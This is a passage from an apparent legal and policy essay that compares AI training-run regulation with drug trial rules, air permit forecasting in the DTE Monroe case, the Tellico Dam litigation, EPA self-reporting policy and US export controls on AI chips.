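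The trial had a stopping rule, but it required severe reactions in four of the eight members of a group, so one volunteer's collapse did not trigger it. The researchers also set doses using out-of-date information. When they started the 50 mg group, the latest available measurements of how the drug moved through the body came from the 10 mg group. The plan's largest relative dose increase, from 20 to 50 mg, came near the top of the range, where smaller increases would have been common sense.

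The animal data had suggested that fully blocking the enzyme in humans would take 10 to 40 mg, but 5 mg was almost enough, so the last group was taking about ten times the dose that seemed useful. Nobody could have known this when the regulator approved the trial, but the early volunteers' results showed it, and ANSM's experts thought that Biotrial and Bial should then have revised the plan.

The experts nevertheless concluded that the trial file and protocol complied with the applicable rules. The French social affairs inspectorate, IGAS (2016), did not fault the conditions of the trial's authorisation, but it criticised how the companies responded when the trial went wrong. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Biotrial criticised over fatal Phase I study by France's social affairs inspectorate* (2016) reports that the companies told the authorities only on 14 January, four days after the first volunteer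 went to hospital. Biotrial rejected the inspectorate's account, according to CenterWatch's *Biotrial contests Marisol Touraine’s statement, disagrees with IGAS*.

US rules give a company up to seven days to report an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction in a trial. A report after four days would have met that limit, although all six volunteers had gone to hospital by then. A reporting deadline for AI would have to be shorter than the time in which the danger could spread, which might be hours for a model with internet access.

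The Rennes trial is the strongest evidence against relying on conduct rules alone, because it followed its approved plan and still killed someone. But better conduct rules, such as a duty to stop after one serious reaction and to update the plan as results arrived, would have guided Biotrial's decisions about the brain scan and the dosing schedule, whereas strict liability for the result would not have. An AI developer that begins a larger training run before it finishes testing its last model makes the same mistake as the researchers who set the 50 mg dose using data from the 10 mg group.

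The FDA put all trials of drugs that block this enzyme on hold, including a Johnson & Johnson trial for social anxiety that paused from January to December 2016, as *The effects of inhibition of fatty acid amide hydrolase (FAAH)* recounts. After nearly 18 months of investigation, American and European regulators concluded that the harm was specific to BIA 10-2474, according to *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*. If one AI developer found a banned capability, a regulator might likewise want to pause competitors that used similar methods. Such a pause could be justified at the time and later prove unnecessary, so treating those competitors as violators would make little sense.

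### Dosing one person first

European regulators had issued guidance on first human trials in 2007, after the London disaster, with special precautions for high-risk drugs, but BIA 10-2474 did not meet the guidance's criteria for high risk. The Rennes researchers applied the lesson from London only in the single-dose groups, where they treated two people, one with the drug and one with a placebo, before the other six. Everyone in each repeated-dose group started together.

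The European Medicines Agency's 2017 revision, *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*, applies the precaution to both kinds of group. One volunteer should normally take the drug first, possibly alongside one taking a placebo, and the researchers should review the results before treating the rest. They should also review each group's data before starting the next and set a maximum exposure in advance. For healthy volunteers, that maximum should generally stay within the range in which the drug is expected to have its intended effect.

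The guideline also calls for unambiguous stopping rules. In trials on healthy volunteers, dosing should stop after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after two severe but non-serious reactions in the same group. Researchers must specify in the rule whether the stop is final or temporary. They can restart without new permission only if the review's conclusion falls entirely within conditions they wrote down beforehand.

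*Safety, pharmacokinetics, and antimalarial activity*, for example, reports a malaria drug trial in which two volunteers, one of them on placebo, went first in the 2,100 mg group. Several temporary side effects followed, and the safety committee decided not to enrol the group's other six members.

This precaution works less well when the harm is slow to appear. If one volunteer in Rennes had started two days before the others, the others would have taken three doses instead of five by the time he fell ill. That might have helped, but nobody knows whether it would have been enough. The AI equivalent would be to test one restricted copy of a model before giving the model to all the company's staff. That would do little about a capability that appeared only after weeks of use or further training.

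### Monitoring committees and repeated looks

In large trials, patients and their doctors usually don't know who is taking the drug, and the company does not see the results by group until the end. A data monitoring committee can see them earlier. The University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of course slides, describes a typical committee as three to nine outside experts who meet once or twice a year. They recommend whether to continue the trial. The company makes the decision, but it almost always follows their recommendation.

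Researchers planned to enrol 636 mother-and-baby pairs in a trial of whether the drug AZT prevented mothers from passing HIV to their babies. After 363 births, 13 babies in the AZT group had the virus, compared with 40 in the placebo group. Continuing the trial meant withholding a drug that apparently worked, but stopping it would have misled doctors if the result was due to chance.

US law leaves most companies free to decide whether to have a data monitoring committee. Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) says that federal rules require one only for emergency research done without patients' consent. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) gives advice on when one is useful, but it is still a draft. An AI law that required someone outside the company to decide whether training continued would have to go further than drug law.

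Checking the results repeatedly also makes the committee more likely to mistake chance for a real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if a drug with no effect would produce one at least that extreme less than 5% of the time. If the committee makes five evenly spaced checks and stops whenever a result passes that test, a useless drug will pass about 14% of the time.

In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed thresholds that start very high and fall with each check. The thresholds apply to the z-score, which measures how far the result is from no effect, in units of its random error. At check i, the z-score must exceed a/√i, where a is a constant that keeps the total false alarm rate at 5%. For five checks, a is 4.562.

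| Check | False alarms so far, using 5% each time | O'Brien-Fleming z-score | Equivalent significance level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.0% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 2.63 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 12.6% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

The AZT result had a z-score of 4.03 a little over halfway through the trial, comfortably above the threshold for the third check.

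Repeated tests during training create a similar risk. Suppose a developer tests five snapshots with a test that wrongly flags 5% of lawful models. A lawful run then has about a 14% chance of at least one flag if the errors overlap as they do in a drug trial, and a 23% chance if they are independent. A law that punished developers for any flag would therefore be more likely to punish those who tested more often.

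Legislators should not copy the O'Brien-Fleming thresholds directly into an AI law. The thresholds are based on the assumption that a drug's true effect stays the same while evidence accumulates, whereas a model changes between snapshots and may have acquired the capability since the last test. They are also meant to stop researchers from declaring success too early. Applied to a dangerous capability, they would require the strongest evidence at the start of training, when stopping would waste the least work.

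Pausing a run and retesting requires less proof than imposing a penalty, so only the threshold for a penalty has to be adjusted for the number of tests. A false alarm that only stops a run costs fairly little compared with a missed catastrophe. With the invented values from the economic example, going from one check to five would cost about $0.57bn, only $0.17bn of it from extra false alarms. The additional checks would be worthwhile if they raised the chance of catching a banned model from 80% to about 92%.

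Developers can also abuse repeated testing. If a test catches 80% of banned models, a developer that runs it five times on the same banned model has a 67% chance of getting at least one clean result, assuming independent errors. The law should therefore require developers to register their tests in advance and report every result.

### Paying injured volunteers

Drug law can compensate people without treating the company as an offender. After the TGN1412 trial, the Royal Statistical Society recommended insurance for every healthy volunteer in a first human trial. TeGenero, the drug's developer, became insolvent within four months of the trial, which shows that a right to damages against a small company can be worth little.

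Countries have different rules on compensating injured trial participants. US researchers must tell participants in riskier studies whether any compensation is available, but federal rules do not generally require them to provide it. French law requires insurance and makes the company running the trial pay unless it proves it was not at fault, in which case a public fund can compensate the victim.

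The French arrangement suits cases where the company holds most of the evidence, and a legislature could use it for harm from AI models. But the victims of an AI catastrophe, unlike trial volunteers, would not have agreed to take a risk and would be too many for an insurer to cover.

### An FDA for AI

Salvador proposes staged approval for any model whose planned training compute exceeds a high threshold, borrowing most of the details from aircraft certification. Before training, the developer would submit a timeline, security measures and estimates of how the model's capabilities would progress. During training, the regulator would write safety requirements for that model, and the developer would plan an experiment to address each one. After training, the developer would carry out the experiments, and the regulator would decide whether and how the developer could release the model. Salvador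 thinks this is workable because there are few such models and developers build them in similar ways.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they argue that copying drug approval directly would suit AI badly. A pill has a fixed composition, but an AI product is hard to define when developers keep modifying the model and other companies build it into their own software. Regulators know roughly what kinds of harm a drug might do, while the harms from AI are much less certain and may spread from one system to others. They do not reject the idea altogether, but suggest that governments first learn from better testing and other kinds of AI regulation.

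Salvador accepts some of these difficulties, including that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements that would show a model to be safe, or reliable experiments for checking them. Salvador also accepts that a developer could use a model internally without approval. The FDA seldom has this problem, because a drug company gains little from secretly using its own unapproved drugs.

Regulation may also be too slow. Mark and Scher like the FDA's stages because the company stays in contact with the regulator throughout development, but they warn that ordinary US administrative procedure may not keep up with AI. The FDA partly avoids this problem by changing its advice without changing the law. FDA's *Recently Issued Guidance Documents* lists new drafts from June 2026 on how to show that a drug works and on trials that test several drugs under one plan. An AI regulator could update its required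 tests in the same way, although legally binding changes would take longer.

Drug trials and AI training differ most in what can be done after a failed test. A phase 1 trial exposes a few dozen people, and when it stops, the remaining doses can be locked away. Even in 1937, after a poisonous drug had gone on sale, FDA inspectors retrieved the 234 gallons that nobody had used. But if someone steals or publishes a finished model's weights, a hold on the developer doesn't affect the copies. So while a drug regulator can wait for the results of a small trial before dealing with wide distribution, an AI regulator would have to check the developer's security before training began and limit who could use each snapshot during the tests.

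## Environmental permits: forecasts, outcomes and nearly finished projects

US drug law requires a company to get permission before it tests a new drug on people. Air pollution law gives the owners of existing power stations and factories more discretion. They need a permit to modify a plant only if the change will raise emissions significantly, and they make that forecast themselves. This rule is the closest existing parallel to a projection duty for AI developers, and a long dispute over a Michigan power station tested how well it works.

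### A forecast that decides whether a permit is needed

In 1977 Congress began requiring permits for major new sources of air pollution, under a programme called New Source Review. Existing plants were exempt until their owners modified them in a way that increased emissions. Anyone who needs a permit must install modern pollution controls, which can cost many times as much as the modification.

Nobody can measure the emissions from a change to a plant before the change is made. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to compare a plant's current emissions with the most it could emit afterwards. In 1990 a federal appeals court rejected this method in a Wisconsin power company's case because it assumed that the plant would run continuously. Owners now forecast what the plant will actually emit.

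The owner projects the plant's highest annual emissions, P, in the five years after the change, or ten years for some changes that add capacity. It must consider all relevant information, including its business plans and what it has told other regulators. The forecast rise is P − B − D, where B is the baseline, meaning emissions over a recent two-year period, and D is any increase that is unrelated to the change and that the plant could have produced without it. Lawyers call D the demand growth exclusion because the usual example is growth in demand for electricity.

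A rise of 40 tons a year is significant for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen oxides. Two appeals court judges, Rogers and Batchelder (2013), in *United States v. DTE Energy Co*, disagreed about how far EPA could question such a forecast. Rogers's majority opinion also summarises what a power station must do after making one:

| Forecast rise | Duty |
| --- | --- |
| At least 40 tons after the exclusion | Get a permit and install modern controls |
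| 20 to 40 tons after the exclusion | Report the forecast and monitor emissions for five or ten years |
| Under 20 tons after the exclusion, but at least 20 before it | Keep a record of the calculation |
| Under 20 tons even before the exclusion | None |

As a result, an owner that forecasts a rise of 4,000 tons and excludes all of it only has to keep a record, while one that forecasts a rise of 25 tons and excludes nothing must monitor and report for years. The exclusion is the most debatable part of the forecast, yet using it can remove the monitoring that would test it. An AI law should base monitoring requirements on the forecast before any exclusions.

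An owner that goes ahead without a permit because it forecast no significant rise in emissions has still broken the law if the change causes one, however careful the forecast was. New Source Review therefore combines a rule about how owners must forecast with strict liability for the result.

### The overhaul at Monroe

DTE Energy's plant at Monroe is the largest coal-fired power station in Michigan. In March 2010 DTE shut down one of the plant's units for about 83 days to replace boiler tubing and other parts, at a cost of $65m. It forecast that the unit's annual emissions would rise by 3,701 tons of sulphur dioxide and 4,096 tons of nitrogen oxides, each roughly 100 times the threshold. DTE then attributed the whole rise to demand growth, which reduced the forecast increase to zero. It sent the calculation to the state regulator the day before work began.

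The state took no action. EPA learned of the project in May and sued in August, after DTE had finished it. EPA's expert estimated that modern controls would have removed at least 95% of the unit's sulphur dioxide and 90% or more of its nitrogen oxides. DTE was already spending $1.7bn on such equipment at Monroe, so much of the dispute was about how long DTE could wait before installing it.

Emissions did not rise after the overhaul, and in 2011 and 2012 they were lower than before. DTE argued that EPA could not sue unless emissions rose, and in 2011 the trial judge agreed. The appeals court reversed that decision in 2013 by two votes to one. Rogers reasoned that New Source Review would no longer be a review before construction if EPA had to wait for results even when a company had ignored the forecasting rules. But if companies had to defend every forecast to EPA's satisfaction, EPA would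 in effect be approving projects in advance, which its regulations did not require. He therefore concluded that a company could start work without waiting for EPA to respond, but that EPA could sue if the company had broken the rules on how to forecast, for instance by using the wrong baseline.

Batchelder thought this middle course did not exist. She argued that letting EPA ask a court to stop construction because it disagreed with a forecast amounted to requiring prior approval, except that EPA would be the plaintiff instead of the defendant. She also thought the fall in emissions had left the court nothing to decide.

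It matters a great deal who has to act first. Under prior approval, a project cannot start until the regulator approves it, but at Monroe most of the work was done by the time EPA heard about it. A three-month training run could likewise finish before a regulator had read the forecast, disagreed with it and gone to court.

The fall in emissions is also weaker evidence for DTE's forecast than it looks, because soon after EPA sued, the trial judge ordered DTE not to run the unit more than before. EPA also said that DTE was managing the price of the unit's electricity to keep emissions down. Rogers saw nothing wrong with that, since the law's purpose was to prevent increases in pollution. DTE could limit pollution by running the unit less, but an AI developer could not comply with a capability ban by limiting a model's use, because the model would keep its capabilities even if nobody used it.

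### Disagreement over what makes a forecast unlawful

The trial judge ruled for DTE again in 2014. *Industry Notches Another New Source Review Victory* (2014), by DTE's own law firm, Hunton & Williams, reports that he allowed EPA only a "surface review" of the forecast and was "bewildered" by what the agency hoped to gain when emissions had never risen. EPA appealed, and in *United States v. DTE Energy* (2017) the same three appeals judges, Daughtrey, Batchelder and Rogers, each wrote a separate opinion.

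Martha Daughtrey thought the forecast was indefensible. DTE had predicted that emissions would rise by 7,797 tons and attributed the whole rise to demand growth, citing its "business and engineering judgment" but no supporting documents. Before the overhaul, breakdowns had kept the unit out of service almost 20% of the time. The overhaul would let it run for at least 12 more days a year, so she considered the extra emissions related to the work. She wrote that DTE did not have to wait for EPA's approval but had "proceeded at its own risk".

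Rogers, who had written the 2013 opinion, now dissented. An expert for EPA had run DTE's computer model with and without the overhaul, keeping everything else the same, and concluded that fewer breakdowns would cause more generation and pollution. Rogers replied that no regulation required companies to make this comparison or specified how detailed their explanations had to be. DTE had also attributed the rise to the unit's need to make up for a long shutdown of its neighbour in 2013. In his view, EPA was only disputing DTE's interpretation of the evidence.

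Batchelder still thought EPA should lose, but considered herself bound by the 2013 decision and voted with Daughtrey. ACOEL, an association of environmental lawyers, points out that EPA therefore won even though only one of the three judges agreed with it. All three accepted that, under the 2013 decision, later emissions were irrelevant to whether DTE had followed the forecasting rules.

A projection duty for AI could avoid much of this argument by prescribing the method. Suppose a developer forecasts that its next model will be far better at breaking into networks, but attributes the gain to new software tools that would help its current model just as much. The law could require the developer to test the current model with those tools and exclude only the improvement they produce. It could also require the developer to submit its data and calculations, so a court would not have to decide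 whether a single number counts as an explanation.

DTE asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The government replied in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Francisco, Wood and colleagues) that if the need for a permit depended only on later emissions, neither EPA nor the company could know in advance whether one was required. According to Utility Dive, the Court declined the case on December 11, 2017. DTE settled in 2020, agreeing to pay a civil penalty of $1.8m, limit emissions at five power stations and spend $5.5m on an environmental project. No court made a final decision on whether the Monroe forecast was unlawful.

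The consequences can be much more serious when emissions do rise, as they did at EES Coke, a DTE subsidiary that makes fuel for steelmaking. Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* describes a ruling that imposed a $100m penalty, required $20m of spending on the local community and ordered EES Coke to get the missing permit. The court also applied a test that makes a parent company directly liable if it ran the relevant operations itself. An AI law could use the same test for a parent company that directs a subsidiary's training run.

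### How enforcement changed without a change in the duty

Four days before the Supreme Court declined to hear the DTE case, EPA head Pruitt (2017) announced in *New Source Review Preconstruction Permitting Requirements* that the agency would stop "second guessing" companies' emissions forecasts unless there was a clear error, such as using the wrong threshold. Companies could factor their own plans to limit emissions into these forecasts. EPA would not bring new cases like the one against DTE unless emissions had actually risen.

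The regulations still required companies to forecast, but a bad forecast now carried much less risk for them until the result was known. President Biden's EPA withdrew the policy in December 2022. In September 2025, under President Trump, Zeldin (2025) reinstated it in *EPA Policy on Enforceability and Use of the Actual-to-Projected-Actual Applicability Test*, objecting that the withdrawal had given no reasons and had not replaced the policy.

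Waiting for the result may be tolerable with a power station, because the owner can install controls later and pay for the excess pollution, but with a dangerous model, waiting defeats the purpose of forecasting. An AI statute could limit the regulator's discretion by requiring it to audit a certain share of forecasts, or by letting others sue when it does nothing. The Clean Air Act already permits such lawsuits, and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, joined the DTE case on EPA's side.

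EPA also changed the method of calculation in 2020, when it adopted a rule that lets owners count reductions within a project from the start. If a project adds 60 tons with a new boiler and removes 30 by closing an old one, the rise is 30 tons, which is below the threshold. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Defends Eased Emissions Accounting Mandates in Permit Review* (2026) reports that the Biden administration proposed revising the rule and that EPA withdrew the proposal in 2025. A federal appeals court rejected environmental groups' challenge to the rule in July 2026, according to the opinion on FindLaw. Guillén's *DC Circuit upholds Pruitt-era EPA air permitting policy* (2026) notes that the court left open challenges to particular uses of the rule.

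Forecasts and tests of an AI model's capabilities should both leave out safeguards. Developers might want to subtract new safeguards from new capabilities, as a plant subtracts the emissions of old boilers it has closed, but safeguards may not last as a boiler's closure does.

### Permits that prescribe an outcome

A regulator could instead write the desired result into the permit and let the company work out how to achieve it. EPA tried this with San Francisco, whose sewers carry both sewage and rainwater and can overflow into the Pacific during storms. The city's 2019 permit included general bans on violating water quality standards, according to Ballotpedia's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The city complained that it could not tell from these bans what it had to do, and its lawyer told the Supreme Court that the city expected penalties of $10bn.

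In March 2025 the Court ruled 5–4 for San Francisco. According to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Rejects EPA Sewage Permits in San Francisco Win* (2025), Justice Samuel Alito objected in the majority opinion that a city could follow every specific requirement in its permit and still face "crushing penalties" because the water was too dirty, perhaps from someone else's pollution. He wrote that deciding what steps a permit holder should take was EPA's job, because it had the expertise.

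Alito also relied on the history and structure of the Clean Water Act. Before 1972, federal law tried to trace polluted water back to whoever was responsible. This proved difficult, and Congress replaced it with limits on what each polluter could do. The Act also generally protects permit holders from liability if they comply with their permits, and that protection would be worth little if a permit could make them responsible for the condition of the ocean.

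Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented on this point, joined by three colleagues. She argued that in ordinary English a limitation can state a result and leave the recipient to work out how to reach it. San Francisco had repeatedly failed to update its plan for controlling overflows, so EPA lacked the information to write specific conditions and used general ones. She thought the majority had not explained what else EPA could have done.

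Environmental lawyers disagree about how much the ruling will change. One told Bloomberg Law that it upended EPA's 50-year-old approach to these permits, while a law professor said that only two paragraphs of San Francisco's permit would have to change. The Court was interpreting one provision of the Clean Water Act and did not say that the Constitution forbids such conditions, so Congress could authorise them in an AI law.

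The majority's reasoning applies better to some AI conditions than to others. A permit that forbade a developer from contributing to a rise in cyberattacks would have the same defect as San Francisco's permit, because attackers can use many companies' models. If the permit required only that the model be unable to carry out such attacks, compliance would depend almost entirely on the developer's own work, at least until release. But a developer that followed every required step could still face a severe penalty if its honest forecast was wrong.

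Barrett's argument is also strong for AI, because a developer usually knows more about its model than the regulator does. A law could therefore require the regulator to specify steps where it can, and let it set a condition on the result when a developer has withheld the information needed to specify those steps. This would give developers a reason to share what they know.

### A dam that was almost finished

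Even under a good permit system, regulators will sometimes discover a problem late. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company, began building the Tellico Dam in 1967. In 1973 a zoologist found a small fish, the snail darter, in the stretch of river the dam would flood. Later that year Congress passed the Endangered Species Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure that their actions do not threaten the survival of a listed species. The government listed the snail darter in 1975.

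A law student, Hiram Hill, and others sued. The trial judge found that the dam would probably wipe out the fish, but refused to stop it because it was about 80% complete. TVA had spent some $78m, and stopping would have wasted about $53m. An appeals court ordered TVA not to finish the dam. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld that order six to three, although spending had passed $100m and Congress had kept funding the dam after hearing about the fish. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost", so judges could not weigh the fish against the money.

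TVA had done nothing wrong when it began building the dam, because the law had not yet been passed and the fish had not yet been discovered. The Court only forbade the last step, closing the gates and flooding the river, and did not punish TVA. Similarly, a court could order a developer to stop training or to secure a model without deciding whether the developer was at fault.

Judges do not always have to stop an activity that lacks a required permit. In 1982 the Supreme Court let the US Navy keep dropping bombs into the sea off Puerto Rico during training exercises while it applied for the water pollution permit it should already have had. The Clean Water Act left judges free to weigh the consequences of ordering a stop. An AI law should state whether a court must stop a training run that lacks a permit or has failed a test. Otherwise, a judge may hesitate to halt one that is nearly finished.

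Congress responded to the Tellico case in 1978 by creating a committee of senior officials that could exempt projects from the Act. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt the dam. One member, the economist Charles Schultze, pointed out that although the dam was 95% complete, its benefits would not cover the cost of finishing it. Congress then exempted the dam through a clause in a spending bill, and TVA closed the gates that November.

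Schultze was right to ignore the money already spent, but a developer that does the same has more reason to finish the closer it gets to the end. Suppose a training run costs $4bn and produces a model worth $6bn, a gain of $2bn as in the earlier economic example. Once the developer has spent 80% of the money, finishing costs another $0.8bn, so it gains $5.2bn by continuing. If inspectors catch 90% of developers that ignore a flag, the fine needed to deter this rises from about $2.2bn at the start of the run to about $5.8bn. Penalties for ignoring a flag should therefore increase as the run progresses.

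The Tellico case also shows how uncertain the facts behind an order can be. Biologists later found snail darters in other rivers, and the government removed the fish from the endangered list in 2022. In 2025 researchers reported that the snail darter was a population of another species. The 1978 order was still reasonable on the evidence available then, because flooding the river was irreversible, whereas the dam could still be finished later. Pausing a training run likewise leaves open whether to finish it, provided the developer keeps the unfinished model secure.

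The best protection against another case like Tellico is to decide before most of the money has been spent, and EPA may be moving the other way. In May 2026 it proposed letting companies build parts of a plant that emit no pollution before they have a New Source Review permit (Roth and Fisher 2026, *EPA Proposes New Rule Clarifying “Begin Actual Construction” under Clean Air Act*). Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers* gives concrete pads and some buildings as examples. One aim is to speed up construction of AI data centres and the power plants that supply them. In comments published by the California Attorney General, a group of states objected that the proposal abandoned a nearly fifty-year-old interpretation of the law.

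An AI law would similarly have to define when a training run begins. Letting a developer buy chips and collect data before it has permission does less harm, because the developer can use them for another model if the regulator refuses, whereas TVA could not do much else with a mostly built dam.

### Whether leniency makes companies report

EPA has also offered companies lower penalties for reporting their own violations, a practical test of the self-reporting theory discussed earlier. Under its audit policy, introduced in 1995 and revised in 2000, a company generally has to report a violation within 21 days of discovering it and correct it within 60. EPA then waives the part of the penalty based on the violation's seriousness, or 75% of that part if the company had no regular system for finding violations. It can still collect any money the company saved by breaking the rules. Repeat violations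 and those that caused serious harm do not qualify.

The policy's effect on reporting is hard to measure because EPA introduced it nationwide all at once, leaving no comparable companies without it. Researchers have instead compared facilities under different amounts of pressure. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to report violations if they had recently faced enforcement, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported. Sarah Stafford found in 2007 that hazardous waste facilities were more likely to report if EPA inspected them often. Leniency seems to work best when companies expect inspections.

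Companies may also report selectively. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared the violations companies reported with those EPA found itself, and concluded in 2004 that the reported ones were typically minor and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. In Stafford's study, facilities that reported violations were less likely to be inspected afterwards, so a company could report a minor violation to make an inspection less likely.

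The evidence on compliance is mixed. Toffel and Short found in 2011 that facilities that reported violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. But these facilities had volunteered, and may have been planning to improve anyway. In a study of Michigan manufacturers, also published in 2011, Mary Evans, Lirong Liu and Stafford found that environmental audits had no significant long-term effect on compliance with hazardous waste rules.

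EPA's policy gives no relief for violations that a company finds through monitoring the law already requires. If an AI regulator copied that condition and capability tests were compulsory, a developer that found a banned capability in one of those tests and reported it at once would get no relief. Relief should cover such reports. The regulator should also keep inspecting developers that report violations, because a company that admits to filing a document late may still be hiding a failed test.

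## Export control: liability when a product's status is uncertain

A company that exports American technology must decide for itself whether it needs a licence, much as DTE decided whether its overhaul needed a permit. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled products, with technical limits for many of them, and the exporter must work out whether its product is on the list. A company that ships without a required licence breaks the law even if it made an honest mistake.

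An exporter unsure of a product's status can send its technical specifications to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and ask for a ruling. The regulations give BIS 14 days to classify a product and 30 days to answer a broader question about the rules. An AI developer could ask for a similar ruling on a finished model, with test results in place of specifications. Before training, the developer could send only its plans and its forecast of the model's capabilities. A ruling at that stage could settle whether the training run needed a permit, but not whether the finished model would be legal.

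### Liability for an honest mistake

The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993). In 1985 Iran Air bought three American signal generators, which test aircraft communications equipment, from a German supplier and sent them from Frankfurt to Iran without the required US licence. Earlier invoices in the supply chain carried a warning that the generators were licensed only for Germany, but Iran Air's invoice did not. Less advanced generators from the same manufacturer could apparently go to Iran without a licence.

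An administrative judge at the Commerce Department thought that the law punished only knowing violations, and that this one deserved a warning at most. The department's head of export administration overruled him, imposed the maximum civil penalty of $100,000 and suspended the airline's export privileges. On appeal, Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg upheld the finding of liability because the statute required knowledge or wilfulness for criminal penalties but mentioned neither for civil ones, and the department had deleted the word "knowingly" from its regulation in 1980. But the court cancelled the penalty because the department had not explained why an inadvertent violation deserved the maximum.

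Iran Air was therefore liable regardless of fault, but fault affected how much it should pay. Like *Balint*, the case is a better precedent for penalising the release of an untested model than for penalising its creation, because Iran Air could have asked about the equipment before shipping it.

The court in *Iran Air* deferred to the department's reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. It left older decisions of this kind standing, and the D.C. Circuit had already relied on *Iran Air* under the current statute in 2022, when it rejected a challenge by FedEx, according to JD Supra. Still, a legislature that wants strict civil liability for AI developers should write it into the statute rather than leave it to a regulator.

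For the amounts, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 764.3 Sanctions* refers to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018:

| | Civil penalty | Criminal penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State of mind | None required | Wilfulness, roughly meaning that the offender knew the conduct was illegal |
| Maximum for each violation | $300,000 ($374,474 after the 2025 inflation adjustment) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | A $1m fine and, for a person, 20 years in prison |

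BIS can also bar a violator from exporting, which may cost more than the fine. The civil maximum would be too low for a capability ban. A developer that trains a banned model and keeps it has made no transaction whose value could raise the maximum above $374,474. In the earlier economic example, a fine of about $310m was needed just to stop the developer from skipping a test.

### What disclosure is worth

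Exporters often discover violations after the goods have left. In a 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it gives "significant weight" to whether the company reported the violation voluntarily. Its penalty guidance halves the starting penalty for companies that did, so in the worst cases they start at up to half the statutory maximum instead of up to the full amount. Since the 2024 rule, deliberately deciding not to report a significant violation has also been a reason for a higher penalty.

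Two settlements show how widely penalties can vary. In 2023 the disk drive manufacturer Seagate agreed to pay $300m for selling Huawei about $1.1bn worth of drives without licences. Seagate had made the drives abroad and believed that US rules did not cover them, and it did not report the sales voluntarily. In 2024 the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries reported that it had sent 74 shipments, worth $17.1m, to a restricted Chinese company after a data-entry error. It paid $500,000, although the maximum penalty was at least $34m. Seagate's penalty was about 27% of the value of its sales, compared with about 3% for GlobalFoundries. Disclosure explains only part of that difference, because Seagate had also sold far more and had done so deliberately.

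Seagate's case is the closer parallel to an AI developer that thinks its model is just outside a ban. Seagate could have asked BIS for an opinion, and its two main competitors had stopped selling to Huawei. A developer that relies on a doubtful reading of the law without asking the regulator has a much weaker claim to leniency than one whose model turned out to have a capability it did not expect.

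The export rules also bar a company from selling, moving, storing or using an item without permission once it knows that someone exported the item illegally. The original violation requires no fault, but the duty to freeze the item begins when the company learns of the violation, like the duty to act in *R v Miller*. An AI law should not copy the export rules' deadline for a full report, which is 180 days after the first notice.

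### Rules that depend on what the exporter knows

A list of controlled products can't cover every dangerous sale, because ordinary pumps and valves can be used in a nuclear weapons programme. Catch-all controls therefore apply to unlisted products. For example, the nuclear rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Title 15* regulations requires a licence for any item under US export jurisdiction if the exporter knows that the buyer will use it for certain nuclear activities.

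The export rules define knowledge broadly to include "awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. An authority can infer this awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them. According to the blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement, this standard has been in the rules since 1996, and foreign bribery law uses the same wording to reach companies that pay bribes through agents. BIS also tells exporters to investigate warning signs, such as a customer whose business does not fit the order, and not to discourage customers from volunteering information.

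The definition is useful for AI because it covers future events. It would apply to a developer that predicted a violation was very likely and trained the model anyway.

But a high probability is too demanding a condition for deciding whether to start training. In the economic example, a run did more harm than good once the chance of a banned model passed 2%, or about 8.4% if the developer ran a check halfway through. Neither figure is a high probability. In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not" in its definition of knowledge, but it never adopted the change, and most of the dangerous runs would have fallen below even that standard. Knowledge in this sense is therefore better suited to deciding how severe a penalty should be than to deciding who needs permission.

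### Chips designed to fit under a limit

Numerical limits give exporters of listed products certainty, but they also make it clear what manufacturers need to design around. In October 2022 the US restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

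Nvidia's A100 could perform 624 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gave it a score of 4,992, and it exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which processed data just as fast but exchanged it at only 400 gigabytes per second.

A year later BIS dropped the condition about data exchange and began counting the score per square millimetre of chip as well. The new rule covered every chip with a score of 4,800, and also weaker ones if they scored at least 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia then designed the H20:

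| Chip | Processing score | Data exchange (GB/s) | Score per mm² | When the US restricted it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | April 2025 |

The H20's score was 1.3% below one limit and its density about 9% below another. It was slow at training models, but it could read its memory faster than Nvidia's much more powerful H100, which helps with running models. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a chip was redesigned around a limit, she would restrict it the next day. The H20 was restricted 16 months later, under a new administration, which agreed to license its sale a few months after that.

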